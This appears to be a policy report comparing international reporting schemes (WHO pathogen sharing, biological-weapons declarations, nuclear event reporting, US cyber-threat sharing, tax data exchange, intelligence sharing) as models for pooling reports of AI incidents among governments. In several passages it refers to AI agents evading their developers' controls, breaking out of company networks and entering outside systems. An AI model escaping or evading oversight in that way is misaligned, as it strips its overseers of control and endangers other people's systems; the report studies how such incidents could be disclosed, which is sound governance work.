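Indonesia withheld virus samples to get better terms. By February 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed 63 people there, out of 167 deaths worldwide since 2003, according to Malani and Laxminarayan. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples free to laboratories in a WHO network, which passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending H5N1 samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Rich countries had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccine, and Indonesia expected to be unable to buy a vaccine it had helped create.

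Indonesia kept notifying WHO of human cases in 2007, but it sent only a few more virus samples while the negotiations continued. Without the samples it withheld, other countries could not track how the virus was changing or check that their vaccines still matched it.

After four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under the framework, countries share samples of potentially pandemic influenza viruses and manufacturers provide benefits in return. A vaccine company that receives samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its output in a pandemic or reserving that share for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use WHO's influenza laboratory network also together pay half of its running costs.

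In the ten-state example, the leading state needed something other than incident reports in return. The influenza framework provides vaccines and money. It relies on diffuse reciprocity, because WHO distributes these benefits by need, not by how many samples a country has sent.

Indonesia succeeded partly because the world feared a pandemic and had no good substitute for its samples. The United States would be in a similar position if governments pooled AI incident reports, because it would supply most of the reports on frontier laboratories. But Indonesia asked for something that other countries could supply. It is less obvious what they could offer the country that already has the leading AI companies, apart from better access to their markets or more lenient regulation.

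The 2011 framework covers only influenza. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens. Participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their output available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The governments left the detailed terms to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement.

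By December 2026, governments had not agreed on the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that they gave themselves another year in May. In July the Africa Group and the European Union presented rival designs. Both include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, but they differ on where to keep samples and genetic data, under what conditions to share them, and when a recipient starts to owe something in return. Governments also disagree on whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

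The September talks on the PABS annex were calm but produced no consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Negotiators had not even agreed on which pathogens the annex would cover. On 13 November, governments reaffirmed that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Fearon's bargaining model predicts such delays when states expect to live with the terms for a long time.

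Some critics doubt that the exchange would work even if governments agreed on it. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that control over samples gives little leverage over manufacturers, who can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. It may also be impractical to prove which sample a company used, and restrictions on data would slow the research that produces vaccines. Love would instead attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of pandemic products, where governments already have power over companies.

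This is the leakage problem from the model of the incident pool. It would probably be worse for AI incidents, because Indonesia's leverage came from physical samples, which are easier to withhold than information.

### How AI incidents differ from outbreaks

As with outbreaks, a country that looks hard for AI incidents will find more of them and may seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. The European Commission, for example, sent its formal questions to two companies that had come forward. Malani and Laxminarayan's condition suggests two ways to narrow the gap between states that report and states that stay silent. Governments could be more lenient with states that report, as proposals to protect them from penalties would be, or more suspicious of states that never do. The second approach would wrongly penalise states that had no incidents.

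Outsiders sometimes detect AI incidents too, as they did at Hugging Face and on the German wiki, much as press reports exposed SARS. But a serious outbreak eventually fills hospitals, while an AI agent that evades its controls and stays inside the company's network may leave evidence only on the company's servers. Outside detection therefore pressures governments to report breakouts that reach other people's systems, but puts very little pressure on them to report near misses.

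Leading AI countries also get less help from reporting than poor countries get from reporting outbreaks. A poor country with a meningitis epidemic needs vaccine it can't afford. The United States has more expertise in frontier AI than anyone it could ask, so in the model's terms p₀ and p₁ are nearly equal and even a small penalty is enough to deter it from reporting. Countries that use AI developed elsewhere, such as Australia, however, have a practical reason to report what they see and ask for help.

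The comparison with AI incidents is weakest for rival states, because a report of cholera or a new Covid-19 variant rarely gives a foreign military useful information. Almost all the evidence from disease therefore concerns trade, tourism and embarrassment rather than the fear of helping an enemy. An exception is the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory working on biological weapons, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. A truthful report would have exposed the weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

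## Reporting records in arms control, nuclear safety and cybersecurity

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union broke at Sverdlovsk, has no inspectors. Its parties instead send each other yearly declarations about their laboratories and vaccine factories, and a party that sends nothing faces no formal penalty. An international system for reporting events at nuclear power plants and a US government programme for sharing data about cyberattacks also rely on goodwill. All three have run long enough to have a record of who contributes when there is no penalty for failing to report.

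### Declarations about biological laboratories

Governments agreed on the declarations, called confidence-building measures, in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine production. A country with nothing to declare can file a form that says so.

Because every party is supposed to file a declaration every year, anyone can see who hasn't. UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024), a page kept by the UN's disarmament office, lists the parties that have filed. In the ten-state game, even short-sighted governments reported when discovery was certain, but only because the others could expel a state that didn't report. A party to the convention that never files can still read the other parties' declarations, including those closed to the public, so it loses nothing when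 they notice that it hasn't filed.

Roughly two-fifths of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention filed declarations in a typical year in the mid-2010s, and somewhat more than half did in the early 2020s. Only a minority make their declarations public. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, consider the declarations a promising tool but describe low participation, little analysis, restricted access to many submissions, and doubts about whether submissions are complete and accurate. The doubts about accuracy have a long history. The Soviet Union took part from the first round in 1987, but its declarations left out the secret weapons programme it was running.

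The share of parties that file reports may exaggerate the problem, because it gives a country with no high-containment laboratories the same weight as one with dozens. When a country without such laboratories files nothing, the others lose almost no information.

Governments may have several reasons for not filing. To complete the forms, officials have to collect data from several ministries and from private firms. Governments may also want to keep their work secret, because research on defending against a pathogen can look much like research on using it, so an honest declaration may alarm a rival, as Jervis's security dilemma would predict. And if few people analyse the declarations, a government that files can expect little in return.

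A government can still gain from filing a declaration even if nobody else reads it. CBW Events (2025) notes that preparing one can help a government implement the convention at home. Officials who have to list their country's laboratories find out which ones it has. A yearly report on AI incidents could likewise give a government a reason to question its own developers, and that benefit would not depend on how much other countries shared.

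Some governments may also fail to report because they disagree about the treaty. According to CBW Events, some parties regard voluntary transparency as a distraction from formal verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas that might later be used in verification. A working group has a mandate to develop both kinds of measures, including legally binding ones (UNIDIR, 2026). A government that wants inspections may put little effort into voluntary forms without wishing to exploit the governments that complete them.

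### Events at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set up an exchange of reports on nuclear plant events in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the next year made the exchange more urgent. In 1983 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened the system to all its members with nuclear power programmes, and the two agencies now run it together. The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* reports 37 participating countries in 2022.

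Reporting to the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System is voluntary. A coordinator in each country decides which events are of international interest and reports what happened, why, and what the plant did about it. According to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), the reports are password-protected, and only people who need them for their work get access. Most readers are technical experts at regulators, plant operators and supporting organisations. The two agencies argue that keeping the reports from the public encourages members to be open about the details.

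The original guidelines, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*, set two levels of secrecy. National authorities could share a "Restricted" report within their own country for official purposes. A "Confidential" report went only to named recipients, who needed the reporting country's permission to share it further. Countries were asked to report near misses as well as accidents, sending a short report within a month and a detailed one normally within three.

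A country without a nuclear plant could receive nuclear incident reports as an observer if it agreed to start reporting once it had a reactor. This is a mild form of conditional access, since the country only had to promise future reports. Most governments would join an AI incident pool in the same position, with no frontier laboratory but perhaps hoping to have one.

If the NEA's staff learned from another source about an unreported event that seemed to meet the criteria, the guidelines allowed them only to ask the country about it.

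| Period | Average number of reports a year |
|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 169 |
| 1991–2000 | 118 |
| 2001–2010 | 77 |
| 2011–2018 | 83 |

*Calculated from the yearly counts published by NEA and IAEA.*

Reports peaked at 231 in 1985 and fell to 63 in 2002. The later figure of about 80 a year is low, at fewer than one report for every five of the world's roughly 440 working reactors. WANO, the plant operators' association, receives several thousand reports a year, many of them about very minor events, and shares them only among its members. Operators therefore appear to tell each other far more than governments do, although a system for significant events should receive fewer reports than one for all events.

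Countries contribute unevenly to international reporting on nuclear events. NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback for Improving Nuclear Safety* (2015) found that some countries reported only the most serious events while others also reported lesser ones. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, a textbook extract, says that countries' contributions are often out of proportion to the number of plants they operate. The agencies avoid comparing countries and warn that the number of reports doesn't measure how safe a country's plants are. This keeps countries that report a lot from looking dangerous, but it also lets those that report little avoid criticism.

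Contributors get other countries' analyses of what went wrong and how to fix it. In Germany, for example, the technical organisation GRS checks whether each lesson applies to German plants and makes recommendations where it does, according to IAEA's *Now Available*. In autumn 2025, participants from 23 countries heard more than 20 presentations on recent events at a meeting near Paris, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). IAEA's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) describes information on the minor events that precede accidents as especially valuable to states with few nuclear facilities, which have little experience of their own to learn from.

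Members don't always use what they receive. The NEA and the IAEA found that the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 included events similar to ones in earlier years, which suggests that some plants had not put the lessons into practice. The NEA's 2015 review also found little follow-up on whether other plants or regulators had made similar repairs.

### Why nuclear rivals stay in the same system

The participants listed in 2020 included the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India, Pakistan and Ukraine. The disclosure models suggest one reason why such rivals can belong to the same pool. Many reports concern things like worn components, faulty procedures and backup diesel generators, from which a foreign military would learn very little. In the earlier example, this means the rival gains almost nothing from a report, so the weight w that the report's author puts on that gain hardly matters.

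Governments also have reason to report because a serious nuclear accident anywhere damages the industry everywhere. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany shut eight of its own reactors, although nothing had gone wrong at them. A government that wants to keep its plants open therefore gains if its report prevents an accident abroad. If that gain outweighs the burden of reporting (b exceeds c), the state does best to report regardless of what other states do. The uneven contributions suggest that this doesn't hold for every country or every event.

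The evidence that confidentiality helps is weaker. It comes mainly from the two agencies that run the system, and no open version exists for comparison. The system's restrictions date from its early years, yet the number of reports later fell by half, so confidentiality can't have been enough to maintain reporting, though it may have made the reports franker.

Governments have a separate duty to report serious emergencies. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only on 28 April 1986, two days after it happened and hours after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Like the later duty to notify WHO of outbreaks, it requires a state to warn others of a danger that could cross its borders, in this case radiation. It doesn't cover the everyday failures that account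 for most reports in the reporting system.

A reporting system like the one for nuclear safety would suit flaws in widely used software better than breakouts by unreleased models. Such flaws affect many countries, as a fault in a common type of generator does.

### Automated sharing of cyber threats

In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which computers exchange signs of cyberattacks, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Federal agencies, companies, local authorities and foreign partners can join. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the service and removes the contributor's name before passing the data on. Participants can receive data without sending any.

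Most participants in CISA's service for sharing cyber threat indicators received them without supplying any. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The service looked successful by other measures, since membership had more than doubled in two years and CISA was distributing millions of indicators.

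Membership then collapsed too. The table's figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

*The totals count some indicators more than once, because CISA distributes them through overlapping collections.*

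In a further audit, published in 2024, the inspector general examined the 93 per cent fall between 2020 and 2022. CISA attributed it partly to a federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. That partner had supplied about 9 million indicators, and its departure reduced the collection for federal agencies by 99 per cent. It left over security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The auditors also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep members.

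The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile because it depended on a single cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The company's platform passes on indicators as customers contribute them, so sharing each additional one probably takes almost no extra effort. This is consistent with the Swiss survey of security managers, in which greater effort was linked to less sharing.

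An AI incident pool could depend just as heavily on the United States, but the comparison with AIS is otherwise loose. Most AIS members belong to one country and have no military secrets to keep from each other. An indicator may also be a single internet address, whereas an incident report can take investigators weeks to write. Yet hardly anyone contributed to AIS, even though contributing took little effort and the recipients were friendly.

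### How much of the silence is free-riding?

Members that don't report may be free-riding, but they may also have nothing they could send, not find the pool worth using, or fear exposure even if everyone else reports in full. Each explanation predicts different behaviour and requires a different remedy.

| Explanation | Behaviour it predicts | What would bring in more reports |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Silent members keep reading | Shutting out those who don't contribute |
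| Lack of capacity | Members with few staff or weak systems send least | Money, training and simpler forms |
| Low usefulness | Silent members stop reading too | Better analysis and more detail |
| Fear of exposure | Members send more to small, trusted groups | Limits on who can read a report |

Free-riding best fits the early years of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the US government's programme for exchanging cyber threat data. In 2018, 243 participants were signed up to receive data but sent none. Free-riding is a poor fit for the later years, because the number of participants fell by 71 per cent between 2020 and 2023 and a free-rider has no reason to leave a free service. Threatening to exclude non-contributors would have had no effect on organisations that were leaving anyway.

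Low usefulness explains the departures better. Of the 17 participants who gave DHS OIG feedback in 2020, 11 complained that the indicators lacked the context needed to decide how to respond to a threat. Some indicators were false alarms. Five participants found the service effective or helpful. The 2025 audit reported more favourable views, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave feedback, and organisations that had given up on AIS were presumably less likely to answer.

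Free-riding may also be why the data were of little use. The 2020 audit named the shortage of contributors as the main obstacle to better data. When few members contribute, the data are poor, which gives members even less reason to contribute. CISA might have prevented this if it had excluded non-contributing members while the data were still worth having, but by 2022 that would probably have been too late. A new AI incident pool would face the same problem from the start, because members would be asked for reports before the pool contained many.

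All three schemes also suffer from a lack of capacity. NEA blames language differences and limited resources for late and inconsistent nuclear reports, and recommends technical help for countries that want to start reporting or report more. The textbook extract attributes the uneven contributions to local organisational problems. In AIS, some federal bodies told CISA they weren't advanced enough to produce indicators others would value. CISA had no staff dedicated to the service in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 the service's manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it.

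However, lack of capacity is hard to distinguish from lack of interest. US federal agencies are not poor by international standards, and the White House had instructed them in a memorandum to take part and set aside the necessary resources. DHS OIG reports that some were still reluctant to spend staff time preparing their knowledge for outsiders. An agency that says it has no staff for reporting may have decided to use them for other work. The same explanation is more credible from a small country with one overworked biosecurity official.

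Fear of exposure has the most consistent support, because members of all three schemes share more readily with narrower audiences. Most parties to the biological convention don't publish their declarations, and the nuclear system is closed to the public. CISA officials told the auditors that federal bodies were reluctant to put information into the public collection of AIS, and that some preferred to share only with other federal bodies. In 2018 the federal collections held about 4 million indicators, while the collection for private participants held about 400,000. Part of that gap may be due to legal or policy restrictions that allow some agencies to share only within their own sector.

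The partner that left over security concerns is the clearest individual case. It had been by far the most generous federal contributor, so it can't have been a free-rider, and threatening to cut off its access wouldn't have addressed its concerns. It would have needed a safer way to share. CISA already hid contributors' names, but members who don't know who sent what can't return a favour or punish non-contributors the way players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment did.

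Unlike some tax and intelligence arrangements, none of the three schemes limits the exchange to members that reciprocate, so their records do not directly show whether excluding members that do not report would increase reporting. The records are better evidence that free-riding is one of several reasons members do not report than of how important a reason it is.

A more basic limit is that none of these records counts unreported events. The number of nuclear reports could have halved because plants became safer, coordinators became more selective or governments became less forthcoming. NEA notes that events that can lead to accidents had become rarer and less severe, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others. Nobody knows how many attacks were seen in 2018 by the 243 AIS participants that shared nothing. The list of biological declarations comes closest to recording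 what went unreported because it identifies the parties that sent nothing, but it doesn't show what the other parties left out.

An AI incident pool could borrow the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly form, including the option to declare that nothing happened. Members could then distinguish a government that reported no incidents from one that had not replied. A government could still hide a breakout by filing an empty form, as the Soviet declarations show, but it would be making a false statement that a later discovery could expose.

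## Tax data and intelligence: exchange with conditions attached

Tax authorities and intelligence agencies often attach conditions to what they share, which none of those three schemes did. Before a country receives anything, it may have to send its own data, show that it can keep secrets, or let a partner supervise its work. These conditions have held best where somebody could check what a country sent and a powerful state wanted the exchange to work.

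### Why would a tax haven report its depositors?

People in high-tax countries can put savings in a foreign bank and not report the interest. Their tax authority can collect what they owe only if it learns who holds the account, but the bank's country risks losing the deposits if it shares the holder's name. Bacchetta and Espinosa (2000), in *Exchange-of-Information Clauses in International Tax Treaties*, note that governments have few incentives to help foreign tax authorities, and that treaties typically make such help conditional on reciprocity.

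*Incentives and Information Exchange in International Taxation* (Keen and Ligthart, 2004) models two countries that differ only in population. Residents can save at home, or abroad at a cost that varies from person to person. Each country taxes foreigners' savings at the rate that brings it the most revenue, which is half the rate it charges its own residents. Without information exchange, people who save abroad pay only that lower tax. With it, their home tax authority finds out about a proportion p of the accounts and collects the difference on those.

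The table applies these formulas to a large country with 100 residents and a smaller neighbour. Every resident owes 1 in tax at home, the cost of saving abroad ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and p is 0.5.

| Residents of the small country | Small country, no exchange | Small country, exchange | Large country, no exchange | Large country, exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 28.75 | 55 | 83.75 |
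| 40 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 86.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 53.1 | 62.5 | 87.5 |

*Tax revenue, calculated from the formulas of Keen and Ligthart (illustrative numbers).*

With 20 residents, the small country collects 12.5 less from foreign depositors, because only half as many come. It collects 6.25 more from its own residents, because fewer of them save abroad and it learns about half of those who do. The small country gains from reciprocal exchange only if it has enough taxpayers of its own for the returned information to make up for the lost deposits. In the model, its population must exceed 1/(3 − p) of the large country's, which is 40 per cent here.

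The large country could also hand back part of the extra tax it collects. But this revenue sharing makes each foreign depositor more valuable to the country that holds the account, so both countries cut their tax on foreigners to attract more of them, and their combined revenue falls. Keen and Ligthart find that no such share can persuade a country with less than a third of its partner's population to share information. In the example, revenue sharing makes a difference only if the small country has between 33 and 40 residents. Of the 35 jurisdictions that the OECD had listed as tax havens, 21 had fewer than 100,000 people.

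A fixed payment that doesn't depend on the tax collected would avoid the side effect. In the first row, exchange raises the two countries' combined revenue from 90 to 112.5, so the large country could cover the small one's loss and still gain 22.5. The solution was similar in the ten-state incident pool, where the other members compensated the leading state with something other than reports.

The larger countries instead used threats to get havens to cooperate. OECD members threatened "defensive measures" against those that refused to provide information. By 2004, 30 of the 35 listed havens had promised to provide it, although no country was sharing the resulting revenue with them.

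### The Common Reporting Standard

In 2014 governments agreed on a much more ambitious scheme, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks and other financial institutions identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to their own tax authority. That authority sends the data each year to the countries where the account holders live. Before the standard, a tax authority had to ask for information and give grounds for suspecting someone (Parrinello 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*). Automatic exchanges began in 2017, and by 2022 the reports covered about €12.6 trillion of offshore wealth.

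A country has to pass an assessment of its safeguards before it receives any tax data. Under the OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment*, it must keep the information confidential, protect it properly and use it only as the exchange agreement allows. The Global Forum, a body of more than 170 members that oversees the standard, carries out the assessment both before and after exchanges begin. OECD rules also require each participant to have a legal basis for exchanging data with every interested country that has adequate safeguards.

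Another condition is reciprocity, meaning that a country must be able to collect and send data to receive them. Parrinello thinks this rule gives countries an incentive to join, but wants governments to relax it for those that lack the staff and systems to comply. Some governments have cited reciprocity as a reason not to share with developing countries at all. Even so, participation is growing, and 41 developing countries now exchange data automatically, according to the tax news site RegFollower.

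Reciprocity can't explain why some of the most important tax havens take part, and pressure from larger economies is a more likely explanation. The Cayman Islands, Bermuda and nine other jurisdictions have no direct taxes, so they send data and choose to receive none, according to a Global Forum statement quoted by the campaign group Tax Justice Network. Threatening to cut off their access to data would therefore have no effect.

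The Global Forum also reviews whether members keep their promises. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) covers the laws of 118 jurisdictions. Reviewers made 966 recommendations, and governments had acted on 735. The necessary laws were fully or substantially in place in 97 per cent of jurisdictions.

Enforcement was weaker. In initial reviews of 108 jurisdictions, mostly completed in 2022, the Global Forum rated 63 per cent "on track", 18 per cent partially compliant and 19 per cent non-compliant. The non-compliant jurisdictions generally sent data every year but lacked complete systems for checking that their banks had reported accurately. These published ratings resemble the public monitor in Naghizadeh and Liu's model, except that the reviewers judge a country's enforcement system rather than each year's data.

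### What happened to the deposits

*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) tested whether depositors moved money out of tax havens when the standard was introduced. It used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of one country hold in another country's banks. The figures covered depositors from 41 EU and OECD countries from the end of 2014 to September 2017.

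The researchers compared six havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Hong Kong, with non-havens before and after each country adopted the standard. Deposits in the havens fell by 11.5 per cent relative to those in the non-havens. NHH's 2021 summary of the article puts the fall at about $45 billion. A general decline in foreign saving can't explain this drop, because countries passed their laws on different dates and the comparison allowed for changes in the depositors' home countries.

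The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, makes foreign banks report on their American customers. Banks that refuse face a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States. The US government sends much less information in return. According to Casi and colleagues' working paper, it gave its partners no information on who ultimately owned accounts held through shell companies.

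The working paper found that foreign deposits in the United States rose by 10.9 per cent relative to other non-haven countries after the standard took effect. The published article puts the increase at about $55 billion. The United States, which received data under its own law but stayed outside the common system, therefore seems to have attracted depositors who wanted secrecy.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the fall in the havens. The data don't track individual accounts, so the similar totals don't prove that the same money moved. The American estimate also covers only one country, and anything else that drew foreign savings there in those years could have contributed.

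Later studies support the main findings. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2021) found that automatic exchange significantly reduced cross-border deposits, mainly because households withdrew money, some of which they moved to havens outside the system. Another study, summarised by the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimates that automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by an average of 25 per cent. Exchange on request seemed to be much less effective.

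The fall in deposits may understate what the standard achieved, because someone can leave money in Switzerland and start paying tax on it. Research using Danish tax records, which Parrinello summarises, suggests that the standard closed about 70 per cent of Denmark's offshore tax gap, even though total offshore wealth has not fallen. Other countries may have gained less, since the benefit depends on how good the data are and how well the tax authority uses them.

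Much also depends on whether the sending country checks its banks. In a study by Alstadsæter and colleagues, also summarised by Parrinello, strong enforcement in a haven increased the money people brought home by up to 73 per cent. Where enforcement was weak, depositors did not respond. Wealth reported from havens is still about 40 per cent below estimates of what people hold there.

Some of the missing wealth is held through shell companies. In Denmark and Britain, only 60 per cent of the shell companies that should have revealed their owners could be matched to those owners. Banks can also leave the reporting to small investment firms, some of which the banks' own clients control. According to leaked records, one Isle of Man bank did not itself have to report 81 per cent of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin,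 2025) found that clients who faced a higher risk of being reported closed their accounts in advance.

Outsiders struggle to measure these gaps because only the two governments involved see each exchange. Many tax authorities publish very little, so Boas, Collin and colleagues had to assemble totals from 16 countries themselves for *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (2025).

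### Sharing secrets with a stronger partner

Intelligence agencies have no bank records or published reviews to help them detect cheating by their partners. *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (Walsh, 2007) describes how either side can cheat. The sender can invent intelligence, withhold it or exaggerate how good its sources are. The recipient can pass it to a third country or lose it to a spy. Agencies rarely reveal their sources even to other parts of their own government, so partners have trouble detecting any of this. A government that has been cheated can hardly complain in public, because it would have to reveal details of the secrets involved.

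States can reduce the risk by sharing only on topics where their interests align and by specifying what each will provide. Walsh argues that if this isn't enough, a powerful state may offer a weaker one money or protection in return for the right to supervise its intelligence service. The stronger state can then inspect its partner's work, withdraw benefits if it finds cheating, and even reorganise the service. Both sides have reason to accept this if the intelligence is valuable, betrayal would do serious harm and supervision is affordable.

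Walsh's main example is West Germany after the Second World War. Reinhard Gehlen, a former head of German military intelligence on the eastern front, ran an organisation that knew far more about Soviet forces than the Americans did. The Americans wanted its reports but feared that it employed Soviet agents, or former Nazis whom the Soviet Union could blackmail. The CIA therefore attached staff to every department, received all the organisation's reports and insisted on knowing who worked there. It also paid for much of the operation. The arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

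The United States supervised Britain much less closely, because it expected the two countries' interests to coincide. Even so, they agreed on common security procedures, and American staff at listening posts in British territory had direct access to most of the raw intercepts. The arrangement also protected Britain. Both sides expected to share most of what they collected, so if the United States withheld intelligence, Britain could treat that as a clear sign that its partner was ignoring British interests.

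Two cases with the same dominant state can't show how common such arrangements are, and the United States was occupying West Germany when this one began. Walsh replies that the Americans negotiated and paid for their control when they could have collected the intelligence themselves. But Bock tested this explanation against two cases in the dissertation *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* and found little support for it in either, and more support for a theory based on democracies recognising and trusting each other.

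Walsh also notes that European Union members worried that partners would withhold intelligence or pass it on, but the EU had done little to let them monitor each other's sharing. A pool of AI incident reports among equals could have the same weakness.

### Evidence for nuclear inspectors

An international organisation can sometimes protect secrets without a dominant state supervising the others. In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They kept the evidence secret, although they recognised that publishing it would help other countries respond. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, calls this a disclosure dilemma. Disclosing evidence of a violation helps governments enforce a rule, but it may also show the violator how they got the evidence. A government that learns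 its phone call was intercepted, for example, will change how it communicates.

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can resolve the dilemma by acting as a "bank vault" that receives evidence, analyses it and acts on it without circulating it widely. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they tested this on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, using new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the agency and an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. When the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states gave it more, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

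This is better evidence for confidentiality than the power-plant system provides, because Carnegie and Carson could compare what states disclosed as the agency's protections changed over time. But growing alarm about secret weapons programmes might have led to both the stronger protections and the extra intelligence.

The study also concerns states that inform on others. A government that reports a breakout at one of its own companies gains nothing from exposing a violator. An incident pool would more closely resemble the nuclear case if Australia or the European Commission reported on an American company, or if an intelligence agency learned of an accident that a rival had hidden. Carnegie and Carson warn that secrecy gives informed states subtle influence, because they choose which violations to reveal. For example, the United States could report Chinese accidents to the pool and withhold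 its own.

Their theory also covers companies' secrets, which matter more for most AI incidents. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada had information that could have helped clear its name but withheld much of it. A secure place to submit evidence might also help a government that wants to warn others about an AI breakout without revealing how its company trains models.

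### Which conditions do AI incident reports meet?

| Condition | Tax data | Intelligence | AI incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that others can check | Bank accounts, which tax authorities compare with tax returns | In West Germany, American staff saw the work at its source | Company logs, which outsiders have seen only in part |
| Sanctions by a powerful state | Threats against havens, and American penalties for foreign banks | The United States could withdraw money and protection | The most powerful state would also supply the most reports |
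| Trusted custody | Tests of a country's safeguards before it receives data | Common security rules, or a protected international body | Feasible among allies, much harder between rivals |

Tax data are unusually easy to check because a bank account exists whether or not its owner has broken the law, and the bank needs accurate records for its own business. An AI breakout may leave traces only in the developer's logs, which a foreign government would normally never see. That government could check a report itself only if the agents had also entered systems in its own country, as they did in Australia. Governments could make incident reports easier to check by requiring developers to keep logs and sending inspectors to examine them. The experience of the tax havens suggests that the inspections would matter more than the legal requirement to keep logs.

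Sanctions are harder to transfer from tax to AI. Much like the small country in Keen and Ligthart's model, the leading AI state would supply more useful information than it received. Larger states could threaten tax havens, but few governments could credibly threaten the United States. It stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard and, if Casi and colleagues are right, gained deposits as a result.

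Other governments have more power over American companies than over the American government. FATCA worked because foreign banks needed access to American markets, and the EU can likewise demand reports from developers that want to sell in Europe. If the EU extended its reporting duty to models that never reach the market, it would have more reports to exchange with the United States and others. Companies might then move risky tests to countries with looser rules, as depositors seem to have done with their savings. Data centres and research staff are much harder to move than savings, though.

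Custody is the easiest of the three to arrange, at least among allies. Many governments already let others assess their data security before receiving tax records, and the United States and Britain have shared far more sensitive material for decades. But nuclear inspectors can act on a secret without telling anyone else, while an incident report is mainly useful to the governments and companies that have to fix their own systems. A trusted body could keep the full report and send out a warning about the software flaw. This would be less helpful to evaluators abroad who wanted to know why the agents had tried to escape.

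Even if rival governments shared incident reports through a secure vault, each would wonder what the other had left out. The CIA dealt with that doubt in West Germany by placing its own staff inside its partner's organisation. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other do this.

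## What governments have done about AI incidents so far

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, though they are unlikely to let inspectors into each other's AI companies. Between 21 September and 9 November, other governments called on each other to share incident reports, proposed a pilot scheme and signed a declaration on early warning. Under their published terms, none of these four initiatives requires a government to report anything.

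### The US–China channel

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that China did not say at first whether it would accept. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the system later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

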